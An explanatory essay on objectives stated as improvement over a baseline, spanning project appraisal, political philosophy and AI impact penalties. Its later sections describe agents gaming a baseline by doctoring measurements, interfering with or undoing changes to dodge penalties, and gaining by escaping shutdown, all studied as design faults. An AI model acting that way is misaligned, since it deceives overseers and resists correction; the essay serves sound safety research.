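# Objectives Stated as Improvement, and the Choice of a Baseline

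## What does "make things better than now" ask for?

An improvement objective scores an outcome by how much better it is than a baseline, without specifying a final state to reach. "Leave the lake cleaner than you found it" is an improvement objective, but "Bring the lake up to drinking-water standard" is not, because it specifies a final state. The baseline can be a state of the world, a course of events, or the results of some other way of acting. Welfare economists use a baseline when they call a change that helps somebody and hurts nobody a Pareto improvement, and philosophers use one when they ask whether an act harmed anyone. Over the past decade, AI researchers have used baselines to design agents that do a job without disrupting their surroundings.

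The baseline in "better than now" is ambiguous because the world keeps changing while the work goes on. "Now" may mean the day the work began, or today as it would have been without the work.

People who appraise public projects call this the difference between "before versus after" and "with versus without" comparisons. Pannell Discussions' *Ranking environmental projects 3* gives the example of an environmental asset with a value of 57 on some scale. A proposed project would raise it to 76 over 25 years, and without the project it would fall to 37. The benefit of the project is 76 − 37 = 39. Subtracting today's value gives only 19, which leaves out the decline that the project prevents. In its guidance on environmental rules, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) also treats the baseline as the state of the economy without the regulation, and measures the rule's effects from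 there.

### States, policies and rewards

Most of the exact vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Time runs in steps. A state is the condition of the world at one step, which for a lake might include its clarity, oxygen level and fish. An action is what the agent does in that step, such as opening a sluice, and a policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. The reward is a number that measures how good a given action is in a given state.

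Rewards cover one step at a time, so a further quantity has to add them up. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the value function of a policy π, for a run that begins in state s₀ and ends after step n, as

Vπ(s₀) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ)]

where R is the reward function, a₀, a₁ and so on are the actions, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen, weighted by its probability. Many authors also multiply later rewards by a discount factor below one, so that a reward far in the future counts for less than the same reward today.

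With V as a measure of how good an outcome is, an improvement objective has the form

improvement = V(outcome) − V(baseline).

V can be the expected total reward of a whole run, as in Murphy's formula, or a measurement taken on one date, as in the lake example below.

### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out three baselines that later authors have mostly kept. The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began to act, and it stays fixed. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. It changes over time, because rivers keep flowing and other people keep acting, but in principle the agent's own conduct cannot alter it. The stepwise baseline keeps the effects of the agent's earlier actions and is the state that would have followed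 if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest one.

Papers use different names for the baseline. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call it a "default world", which may be the initial state, the result of inaction from the start, or the result of inaction from the present state onwards. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers the same three candidates and adopts the third, stepwise baseline, partly because an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty under it.

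Two of the three baselines depend on what "doing nothing" means. It usually means a no-op, the action of doing nothing for one time step, which Krakovna and colleagues give the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. It can also mean that nobody ever deployed the agent. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the two can differ, because the mere presence of an agent can influence its surroundings. For example, farmers who hear that a machine now looks after the lake may stop looking after it themselves. A no-op can also cause harm. If the agent is driving a car on a highway, doing nothing probably ends in a crash.

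The baselines also differ in how much information they require. Using the starting state requires only a record of it, but *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which describes a set of simulated worlds for studying side effects, notes that this baseline counts every natural change as the agent's side effect. The inaction baseline requires simulating the whole period without the agent, and where chance plays a part, the simulation can end in different states. *SafeLife 1.0* therefore uses a distribution of possible inaction states as its baseline. Outside a simulator, what would have happened without the agent has to be forecast. Pannell Discussions lists weak thinking about the "without" case as a common failing of project appraisal that sometimes inflates the benefits.

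### A lake over two years

Suppose a lake has a quality score of 100 and loses 20 points a year if nobody intervenes. An agent carries out a plan under which the score falls to 90 after one year and 80 after two.

| | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Lake under the agent's plan | 90 | 80 |
| Starting-state baseline | 100 | 100 |
| Inaction baseline | 80 | 60 |
| Stepwise baseline | 80 | 70 |
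| Improvement on the starting state | −10 | −20 |
| Improvement on inaction | +10 | +20 |
| Improvement on the stepwise baseline | +10 | +10 |

After two years under the same plan, the same lake is 20 points worse, 20 points better or 10 points better, depending on the baseline. The −20 combines the 40 points the lake would have lost anyway with the 20 points the agent saved. The +20 is what the agent saved over both years. The +10 is what it saved in the second year alone, when the lake started at 90 and the agent held it at 80, while neglect would have taken it to 70. The first year's savings are not counted in the +10 because the baseline already includes them.

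The two yearly stepwise scores add up to 10 + 10 = 20, the same as the inaction score. The totals match because this lake loses 20 points a year whatever its condition. If it lost a fifth of its current score each year, the inaction baseline after two years would be 64 and the stepwise baseline 72. The inaction score would be 16, and the two stepwise scores would add up to 18.

A recovering lake's score would rise from 100 to 120 within the year without help, but under the agent it reaches only 110. The lake is 10 points better than it was at the start and 10 points worse than it would have been if the agent had done nothing. A before-and-after report would present this as a success, and nothing in the lake's record would contradict it, because the missing 10 points exist only in a forecast. Pannell Discussions describes a milder version, in which a project encourages farmers to adopt an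 environmentally beneficial crop so profitable that they would have adopted it anyway. The project does no damage, but nearly all of its apparent benefit is illusory.

Where people are already working on a problem, the recovering lake may be the more typical case. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a toy world, a grid of squares, in which human activity moves the state step by step towards a square that people want to reach. Without any agent, the expected total of discounted rewards is about 7.8. Of this, about 4.1 is what the starting state would yield if it persisted, and 3.7 comes from the improvements people would make. An agent that replaced those efforts and achieved a total of 6 would therefore do better than a world frozen at its starting point but worse than no agent at all.

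### When the baseline changes a decision

So far, changing the baseline has changed the agent's scores but given it no reason to act differently. Suppose the agent must choose among three plans for the declining lake, which end after two years at 80, 75 and 65. The plans score −20, −25 and −35 against the starting state, and +20, +15 and +5 against inaction, so their order is the same. In general, if b is the same number for every action, then V(a) − b is greater than V(a′) − b exactly when V(a) is greater than V(a′). An agent that maximises the difference between the outcome and a fixed baseline therefore picks the plan that reaches 80, whichever baseline its designers chose. For this agent, "make it better than now" has the same effect as "make it as good as possible", and the baseline adds no restraint.

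*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) points out that in medicine, too, the treatment with the best expected outcome is the one with the largest expected advantage over no treatment. Subtracting a baseline can still help with learning. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) discusses teams of agents that all receive one shared reward, which makes it hard for each agent to tell what it contributed. A "difference reward" gives an agent a clearer signal by subtracting what the team would have earned if that agent had taken a default action while the others acted as they did. The subtracted term does not depend on the agent's actual action, so whatever the agent does to raise the difference also raises the team's reward.

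The cancellation requires all the options to share one baseline, and two different projects do not share one in a before-and-after comparison. Suppose the asset that would go from 57 to 37 without help and to 76 with it competes for money with a second asset, which stands at 50 and would recover to 70 unaided or reach 80 with a project. The second project has the larger before-and-after gain, 30 against 19. But the first has the larger with-and-without gain, 39 against 10, and is the better choice: funding it leaves the two assets at 76 + 70 = 146, while funding the second leaves them at 37 + 80 = 117.

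Even a fixed baseline changes behaviour when it is used as a floor, meaning the agent may act only if V(a) ≥ b. With the floor at 60, all three plans for the lake pass. With the floor at 100, none does, and an agent that must do nothing unless it can meet the floor will let the lake sink to 60. Requiring that nothing get worse than today can therefore produce the worst available result.

Marklund and colleagues use the value attained with no agent deployed as the baseline that separates beneficial from detrimental performance. They object that regret, the usual measure in reinforcement learning, captures only the distance to the best achievable result. If the best achievable lake were 85, plans that ended at 80 and 55 would have regrets of 5 and 30, and neither figure would show that the plan ending at 55 is worse than leaving the lake alone. They do not think the baseline is enough by itself,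 because even a robot that knocks over a vase falls below it. To grade the damage, they add a lower reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In the toy grid that value is 0, so an agent with a total of 3.9 has fallen halfway from the baseline of 7.8 to the lower point.

A floor can also be too low. *Benchmarking in water project analysis*, a study of cost-benefit methods for water planning, argues that benchmarking against a low "without-project" hurdle can reduce economic welfare. In the lake example, a plan that ends at 65 is above the inaction floor of 60, but a planner who stops there misses the plan that ends at 80.

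When losses weigh more than gains, the baseline also matters because it decides which results count as losses. Suppose each point below the baseline counts three times as much as a point above it. A safe plan ends at 75 for certain, and a risky plan ends at 110 or 50 with equal probability. Measured from 60, the safe plan scores 15 and the risky plan scores ½ × 50 − ½ × 3 × 10 = 10, so the agent chooses the safe plan. If only the baseline changes, to 100, the safe plan scores −3 × 25 = −75 and the risky plan scores ½ × 10 − ½ × 3 × 50 = −70, so the agent chooses the risky one.

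Richens and colleagues apply such a weighting to harm, which they measure for each patient against a default action, here no treatment. Half the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both give a survival rate of 80%. But half of the patients the second treatment kills would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, compared with 0 for the first. If the score is the survival rate minus λ times expected harm, both treatments score 0.8 when λ = 0, but when λ = 1 the first scores 0.8 and the second 0.7.

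Some designs penalize the agent for any distance from the baseline, in either direction. The penalty is |V(a) − b|, so it penalizes an improvement as much as a deterioration of the same size. With a baseline of 60, the penalty is 0 for doing nothing to the lake, 5 for the plan that ends at 65, and 20 for the plan that ends at 80. With a baseline of 100, the penalties are 40, 35 and 20, which reverses the order. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish this "absolute difference" from a "truncated difference", max(b − V(a), 0), which penalizes only outcomes below the baseline. With a baseline of 60, the truncated penalty is 0 for all three options. Impact penalties, which are subtracted from an agent's reward for its task, come in both forms.

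In all these cases, b stayed fixed while the agent chose. If the agent's actions can change b, the score becomes V(a) − b(a), and the agent can raise it by increasing V or by lowering b. Suppose the forecast for the untreated lake rests on measurements the agent supplies. If the agent works honestly and brings the lake to 80, against a forecast of 60, it scores 20. If it does worse work that brings the lake only to 70, but doctors the measurements so that the forecast drops to 40, it scores 30. The assurance that Foerster and colleagues give for difference rewards fails here because the subtracted term depends on the agent's actions. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) offers a remedy in principle, which is to define the reference by what would happen if the agent always followed a set default policy. The paper proves that the agent cannot rig an event defined this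 way.

Resetting the baseline over time makes it depend on the agent's earlier actions, even when nobody cheats. Suppose the lake that loses a fifth of its score each year is managed under one of two plans. The steady plan brings it to 90 and then 80, while the late plan does nothing in the first year and then holds it at 80 through the second. Both end with the same lake, but against the stepwise baseline the steady plan earns 10 + 8 = 18 and the late plan earns 0 + 16 = 16. An overseer who looks only at the latest year compares 8 with 16 and prefers the agent that waited. Resetting the baseline also loosens a limit on damage. On a lake that never changes by itself, a rule that no year's work may lower the score by more than 10 points allows a fall from 100 to 90 and then to 80, whereas the same limit measured from the starting state would not allow a score below 90.

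## Why aim at a direction of improvement and not at a final goal?

An objective that described the desired end state would need no baseline. The main argument for aiming at improvement instead is that people can often tell which of two options is better without knowing which is best. Most of the debate comes from political philosophy, where it is about how to make a society more just.

### Ranking options without knowing the best one

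Many modern theories of justice follow John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) in starting with a description of a perfectly just society. Rawls thought that attempts to deal with actual injustice lack an aim until somebody has worked out the ideal. The economist Amartya Sen disagrees. In his lecture *The Idea of Justice* (2008), he points out that nobody needs to know about Everest to find out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley. In the same way, a United States that gave medical insurance to the more than 40 million people who then lacked it would be more just, even if all its other problems remained. A theory that only sorts societies into "just" and "not just" cannot rank one version of the country above the other, because neither is perfectly just.

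Sen also denies that a description of the ideal would be enough to rank the societies that fall short of it. They fall short in different ways, so someone has to weigh one shortfall against another. Suppose the ideal lake scores 100 for clarity and 100 for fish. Plan A would bring a lake to 70 for clarity and 60 for fish, and plan B to 40 and 80. If both scores count equally, A is 30 + 40 = 70 points short and B is 60 + 20 = 80 points short, so A is closer to the ideal. If fish count three times as much as clarity, A is 150 points short and B only 120, so people who agree on the ideal lake can still disagree about which plan comes closer to it.

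Some comparisons need no weights. For example, a plan C that ends at 50 and 40 is worse than A on both scores. An ordering that ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked is called a partial ordering, and Sen thinks partial orderings are enough for much practical work, such as policies against hunger and illiteracy.

Defenders of Rawls reply that Sen mistakes Rawls's principles for a blueprint for institutions. Valentini's *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice* notes that the principles do not prescribe one set of institutions. Fair equality of opportunity may require affirmative action in a society with racial prejudice, but the policy would violate that principle in a society without any. Understood this way, the principles can serve as V, the measure of how good an outcome is. Sen's comparisons also need a measure, at least for the options at hand, but they do not need its maximum.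 Valentini still wants an account of perfect justice, because without one nobody could say when a society had become completely just. *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice*, a 2010 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, rejects Sen's claim that theories of perfect justice are redundant but agrees that philosophers should give priority to changes that would make societies more just.

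Another argument is historical. The philosopher Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal engineering", in which reformers tackle the most urgent problems one at a time. Part of his reasoning in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) was that people can compare the result of a small reform with what they expected, but after rebuilding a whole society they cannot tell which change caused what. The futurist Kevin Kelly later coined "protopia" for a society that keeps getting slightly better. The philosopher William MacAskill treats the two ideas as one view, "protopianism", in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. He shares the view's distrust of detailed plans for an ideal society, arguing that writers since Plato's *Republic* have described ideal societies that look dystopian to later readers, and that there is no reason to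 expect today's designs to fare better. This record is good evidence against confidence in any particular utopia, but weaker evidence for piecemeal reform, since a fair comparison would also have to count the piecemeal reforms that went wrong.

### The uphill path to a lower peak

The philosopher John Simmons objected to Sen in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). If height stands for justice, somebody who always walks uphill may end up on a foothill. Simmons argues that it matters which of two small peaks is higher only if both lie on equally feasible routes to the highest one. To start reforming without an ideal, he writes, is "simply to dive blind". *The False Promise of Ideal Guidance on the Target View* (Carroll 2016) discusses Simmons's paper at length.

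Gaus (2018), in *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*, gives a numerical example of the problem. In his example, a society must organise four areas of life, each through a market, a bureaucracy or democratic votes. The table lists five arrangements, ordered so that each resembles the ones next to it. The scores reflect the views of an imagined democratic socialist.

| Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
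|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucracy | Market | Bureaucracy | Market | 60 |
| Bureaucracy | Market | Market | Market | 50 (now) |
| Votes | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| Votes | Market | Bureaucracy | Market | Unknown |
| Votes | Market | Votes | Votes | 100 (ideal) |

Putting public goods to the vote brings the society one row closer to the ideal, but it may lower the score to 40, because the rich would control the votes while incomes stayed so unequal. Letting officials set incomes raises the score to 60 but moves the society one row further from the ideal. A reformer who accepts only improvements would let officials set incomes. If these five rows are the only possible arrangements, the reformer would then stop, because the only neighbouring arrangement is worse.

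Subtracting a baseline traps the reformer only if every step must be an improvement or the reformer cannot see past the next step. Measured from the starting state, the ideal scores +50 and the lower peak +10, so a reformer who could foresee the whole route and cared only about its end would accept the drop to 40 on the way to the ideal. The same is true of the stepwise baseline. In a society that does not change by itself, the scores along the route to the ideal start at −10 and add up to +50, but a reformer who looks only one step ahead sees −10 in one direction and +10 in the other.

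How often such lower peaks occur depends on how strongly the parts of a society interact. Gaus borrows a model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, in which N is the number of parts and K is the number of other parts that affect each one. When K is 0, changing one part changes the total value only a little, and the landscape is smooth. When K is N − 1, the value of an arrangement is unrelated to the values of its neighbours. Gaus concludes that as N and K grow, a conflict between local improvement and the ideal becomes practically certain.

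Carroll cites a more extreme example from the social scientist Scott Page. Of the 87,178,291,200 ways to rank 14 options laid out in a line, only 8,192, or about one in 10 million, have a single peak. This proportion holds only if every ranking is equally likely. Single peaks are much more common where similar arrangements tend to have similar value.

Carroll reads Sen as relying on a single-peaked landscape, but Sen's lecture explicitly rejects the idea that a series of better-than comparisons must lead to the best society. Sen promises only improvement, so Simmons has identified a drawback of Sen's approach more than an error in it.

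Gaus accepts this drawback but still mostly opposes pursuing the ideal. The interactions that create lower peaks also make distant arrangements hard to predict. If each area can have one of three types of institution, four areas allow 81 different societies and ten allow 59,049. Social scientists know something about markets that supply private goods, but very little about a society in which markets supply public goods, officials hand out private goods and voters set incomes. The 60 in the table is therefore a reasonable estimate, while the 100 is closer to a guess. Gaus expects that people who got near the ideal would drastically revise their opinion of it. *Political idealism leads us astray*, the Niskanen Center's review of his book on the subject, reports that he finds Sen more right than wrong.

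The disagreement can be put as a question about confidence. Suppose an attempt to reach the ideal ends at 100 with probability p and otherwise leaves the society stuck at 40, while the local improvement gives 60 for certain. The attempt has the better expected result when

100p + 40(1 − p) > 60,

which means when p is above one third. Simmons has to assume that reformers can know enough about the ideal, and about the way there, to be at least that confident. The knowledge can be rough at first: Simmons compares it to heading for the Himalayas and choosing between Everest and K2 on arrival in India. Gaus has to assume that knowledge fades with distance fast enough to keep p below the threshold.

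If the society can turn back from 40 and settle for 60 instead, the threshold falls, because a failed attempt loses only the time spent on it. Carroll raises a difficulty that better forecasts would not remove. People disagree about the principles of justice themselves, so they would not agree on which peak is highest even if they could see them all.

### When getting closer to the ideal makes things worse

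Realising as much of the ideal as circumstances allow is a natural compromise, but it can fail. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed why in 1956 in their general theory of the second best.

Suppose a factory beside a lake makes its product at no cost and can sell q units at a price of 100 − q. Each unit does damage worth 40 to the lake. The net benefit is what the product is worth to its buyers minus the damage, or 60q − q²/2. In the ideal economy, sellers compete and polluters pay for the damage they do.

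| | No charge for damage | Charge of 40 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| One seller | 50 units, net benefit 1,750 | 30 units, net benefit 1,350 |
| Competing sellers | 100 units, net benefit 1,000 | 60 units, net benefit 1,800 |

The single seller keeps the price high to increase profit, which also happens to limit pollution. Breaking up the monopoly alone lowers the net benefit from 1,750 to 1,000, and charging for the damage alone lowers it to 1,350. The net benefit rises only when the two reforms are combined, and then only slightly.

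Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, goes through the proof of the general case. An economy is to maximise welfare F(x₁, …, xₙ), which depends on the amounts of n goods, within the limits of what it can produce, written G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0. At the maximum, every good i satisfies

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ,

where Fᵢ and Gᵢ are the rates at which F and G change with a little more of good i. In words, the rate at which people would be willing to swap two goods equals the rate at which producers can make one in place of the other. Now suppose that something prevents this for good 1, so that F₁/Fₙ = k·G₁/Gₙ with k different from 1. Maximising again with this extra constraint gives new conditions for all the other goods. Each has the old form multiplied by a further factor, and that factor is usually not 1. The old conditions are still achievable for the other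 goods, but meeting them no longer gives the best result.

The theorem has exceptions. The old conditions remain correct if F and G are separable, which roughly means that the goods do not interact in the relevant way, but economists regard this as a special case in an economy with thousands of products. Wiens also argues that the theorem applies beyond economics. If the value of a society depends on freedom, equality and security together, and the ideal balance between two of them is out of reach, then the ideal balance between the other pairs may no longer be worth aiming at.

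The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz offers a reply in defense of approximation. If people describe states by the features that are valuable in themselves, and more of each feature is always better, then the best achievable state is plausibly also the closest to the ideal. In the factory example, competition and pollution charges are only means to net benefit, and by that measure the state worth 1,750 is closer to the ideal of 1,800 than either half-finished reform is. But a reformer who can measure net benefit can compare 1,750 with 1,000 directly, without referring to the ideal.

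Piecemeal reformers also face the second-best problem if they judge each reform by a rule of thumb, such as "more competition is better". If they measure the result instead, they reject both single reforms and stay at 1,750. Here they lose 50 points by being cautious, while a reform programme that stalls halfway loses 450 or more, so starting one is dangerous when nobody knows whether it will be finished. With different numbers, missing the best outcome could be the larger loss. Wiens (2016), in *Assessing ideal theories*, accordingly denies that the theorem refutes aiming at an ideal in general, but holds that it requires those who do so to analyse causes and effects.

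Economists responded in practice by taking the faults of the existing economy into account. According to the survey *Second‐Best Theory* (2017), Arnold Harberger's approach brought second-best analysis into the cost-benefit appraisal of public programmes. Appraisers then compare how the same imperfect economy would do with and without the project.

### Viatopia

MacAskill doubts that piecemeal improvement will be enough while companies are building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain). Many huge problems will arrive at once, and people will need a way to rank them. They might speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down and invest in security, wisdom and the ability to coordinate. In MacAskill's view, protopianism either leaves this choice open or puts quick gains ahead of the long term. Another version of the essay, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence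 society should we aim for?*, compares protopianism in its notes to "hill-climbing" algorithms, which take whatever small step improves on their current position.

MacAskill's alternative is viatopia, an intermediate stage at which society is on course for a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. A viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. If such an outcome is worth 100, a viatopia needs an expected value of at least 50. A society with a 60% chance of a future worth 90 and a 40% chance of one worth 0 has an expected value of 54, so it qualifies even if life in it is hard now. A comfortable society whose future is certain to be worth 40 falls below the threshold.

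Viatopia is thus a state to reach, but people choose it for the futures it could lead to. MacAskill suggests that its features might include material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, and institutions that help people reflect on their values. One full proposal for viatopia is the "long reflection", a stable period, safe from calamity, in which humanity debates what a good future would be. MacAskill also mentions Eric Drexler's related idea of a "Paretotopia", in which AI creates so much abundance that everyone can gain by cooperating.

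MacAskill's proposal assumes that people can recognise a good position without knowing the destination. His examples are a teenager who gets an education before choosing a career, and lost travellers who climb to higher ground to look around. This requires less knowledge than Simmons's approach, because nobody has to describe the final goal. But somebody still has to weigh the items on MacAskill's provisional list against each other, as with clarity and fish in the lake. The list includes both abundance and low catastrophic risk, and these conflict in the choice between speeding up AI and slowing it down. The formal definition derives the weights from the probabilities that "a highly intelligent and well-informed observer" would assign, but no such observer is available to consult.

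A follower of Sen could also answer that comparing options does not require small steps or a short horizon. People can compare the long-run effects of speeding up and slowing down as well as the immediate ones, so far as they can forecast them. This answer gives up the protopian habit of attending only to the most urgent problem, and it is open to Gaus's doubts about forecasting unfamiliar societies. The same doubts apply to viatopia, though less strongly if it is easier to judge that a world war would close off good futures than to say which future is best.

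MacAskill's case against piecemeal reform is strongest for decisions that cannot be reversed. Popper's piecemeal reformers do well because they can notice a mistake and correct it at the next step. MacAskill expects people to make decisions during the transition to superintelligence that could set the course of the future indefinitely, and a mistake in one of those decisions may be impossible to correct.

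## How do the three standard baselines change what an AI agent does?

A robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly will break a vase that stands on the shortest path. Its designers could add a rule about vases, but they could never list everything in the room they want to protect. An impact penalty is meant to cover all of it at once. It reduces the agent's reward by an amount that grows with the difference between the actual state and a baseline state.

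Marklund and colleagues point out that research on side effects uses the baseline to measure and restrain an agent's impact, not to judge its performance. An improvement objective does use it to judge performance, but the candidate baselines are the same, and the experiments on impact penalties show how agents respond to each.

### The penalty and its two parts

Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's total reward at each step as

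r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the reward for the task, sₜ₊₁ is the state that the action leads to, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state at the same moment. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two states into a number, and β sets how much that number counts. Designers can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately, and each choice has its own faults.

The weight β separates side effects from intended effects. Suppose that breaking a vase gives d = 0.3, that β is 10, and that the agent loses 2 points in time by walking round the vase. The penalty for breaking it is 3 points, so the agent walks round. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, but a penalty of 3 points is small beside a reward of 50, so it makes the omelette. A strict ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however large the reward.

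Two of the usual deviation measures use reachability, which describes how easily the agent can get from one state to another:

R(x; y) = max E[γᵣᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps from state x to state y, the maximum is over all policies the agent could follow, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. If y is three steps away and γᵣ is 0.9, the reachability is 0.9³ = 0.729. If the agent can never get to y, the reachability is 0. With γᵣ = 1, the undiscounted case, only the probability of ever reaching y matters.

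The simplest measure, unreachability, is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state:

d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′).

Relative reachability looks at every possible state x and averages the losses of reachability compared with the baseline:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. A room with two vases shows the difference. Ignoring the agent's position, the room has four states, because each vase is either whole or broken. In the baseline state both are whole, and γᵣ is 1.

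| Actual state | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vases whole | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One vase broken | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both vases broken | 1 of 4 | 1 | 0.75 |

Once an agent has broken one vase, the unreachability penalty is at its maximum, so breaking the other adds nothing to it. The relative reachability penalty still increases when the second vase breaks.

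The third measure comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. They assume that designers will get the reward wrong at first and correct it later. The correction comes too late if a factory robot has already wrecked the equipment, so the robot should preserve its ability to pursue the right goal before anybody has told it what that goal is. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of n auxiliary reward functions that stand in for the goals the agent might receive later. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the measure is

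d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|,

where Vᵢ(s) is the largest total reward the agent could still collect from state s if its goal were the i-th auxiliary reward. The auxiliary rewards can be random. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor, so even a goal drawn at random has a fair chance of registering the damage.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent can achieve more by escaping shutdown than by accepting it, so a penalty on losses alone would give the agent no reason to accept.

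### The starting state: respect for what is already there

People have arranged much of the world to suit themselves, which is a good reason for an agent to leave it as it is. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine that Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a fragile vase on the way. Alice has been moving about the room for some time and the vase is still whole, so she has probably taken care not to break it. Shah and colleagues think the inaction baseline is attractive because a state that people have already improved is easier to spoil by acting than by doing nothing.

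The argument is weaker for processes that people have started. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who eats it. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square. Once the customer has eaten, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with a starting-state baseline can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. This is an example of interference, where an agent stays near the baseline by preventing a change that people or nature would have caused.

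Shah and colleagues produced a more destructive case with a toy train running round a track. An agent penalized for every departure from the starting state broke the train at once, because a broken train stays in the same place.

Their own method uses the starting state as evidence about what people want, without trying to preserve it. The robot considers the different rewards Alice might have been pursuing and simulates the ways she could have brought the room to its present state. It then picks the reward that makes this state most probable:

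θ* = argmax ln p(s₀ | θ)

where s₀ is the state the robot finds and θ lists how much Alice cares about each feature, such as the number of broken vases. The train's position at any moment does not help to explain anything about Alice, so the robot gives it no weight and leaves the train alone. In another test, the robot finds two apples in a basket near some trees, infers that Alice wants apples picked, and picks more. The robots with impact penalties pick none.

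The method can only detect preferences that affected the state the robot observes. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it on the way to its goal. The agents with a starting-state or relative-reachability penalty walked round it. Shah and colleagues also gave the robot a complete model of how its world worked and a hand-written list of features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models, and its agents reproduced particular skills in a physics simulator after seeing a single state.

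Krakovna and colleagues expected Shah's method to cause interference in changing environments because it works from the starting state. It caused none in the toy train example, but that was an easy case because the robot knew in advance how trains move.

### Inaction: the world without the agent

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted a penalty that would keep even a very powerful AI safe when its goal was as crude as "make paperclips". Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever succeeds in switching the AI on. The AI maximizes

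U = u − μR

where u is its score for the task, R is the penalty for its impact and μ is a weight. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that no quantity of paperclips can pay for an unlimited impact.

An AI that is certain to be running cannot easily compare its world with one in which it is off. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore propose sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that the gas blocks it. The AI then estimates how much the probabilities of future events differ between X and ¬X.

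It also needs to know which differences matter, because any action at all rearranges atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of their penalty is

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where V is a complete list of values for these quantities, and the maximum is over all such lists. An AI that took over the world would probably disturb some of them on the way. Effects that the AI cannot predict hardly count. If it makes breakfast for a capricious voter whose vote then decides an election, its impact is still low, because it could not have known which way the breakfast would tip the result.

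Impact measured against this baseline includes good effects as well as bad ones. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, it hits in the world without the AI, so deflecting it counts as an enormous impact. To allow the deflection, Armstrong and Levinstein propose using two AIs. Each calculates one coordinate for aiming a laser, and its objective counts only worlds in which the other AI is switched off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI can give the right coordinate and still expect to have little impact. In the real world both are on and the laser hits. The method fails if the AIs can observe each other.

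Armstrong and Levinstein do not think it is safe to lower μ gradually until the AI does something useful, although this looks like a simpler solution. After a long series of reductions with no effect, the next one might go straight past useful behavior to dangerous behavior, and for some tasks there may be no value of μ that makes the AI both useful and safe.

With the inaction baseline, the agent has no reason to stop the customer in the sushi restaurant from eating, since the customer would eat the sushi even if the agent did nothing. The baseline's typical fault is offsetting, in which the agent undoes the effects of its earlier actions to return to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a vase that will break if it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. But the vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so an intact vase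 counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized at every later step unless it puts the vase back.

Suppose the penalty is 2 points a step. An agent that rescues the vase and leaves it alone for 16 more steps ends with 50 − 32 = 18 points. If it instead puts the vase back on the belt and the penalties stop after 3 steps, it ends with 50 − 6 = 44 points. It keeps the reward for the rescue even after putting the vase back.

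Naiff and Goel add that such an agent has an incentive to undo what it did even if undoing it may cause harm. They accept some offsetting, since people usually want a robot to close a door it has opened.

### Stepwise inaction: paying once for each change

The stepwise baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, includes the results of the agent's earlier actions. After the rescue, the baseline for the next step is a world in which the vase is already off the belt, so an agent that does nothing from then on receives no further penalty. If the penalty for the rescue is 2 points, the agent keeps 48. Putting the vase back would bring a new penalty without avoiding an old one. Krakovna and colleagues explain this result by noting that the agent is penalized for each change only once, at the same time as it receives any reward for it.

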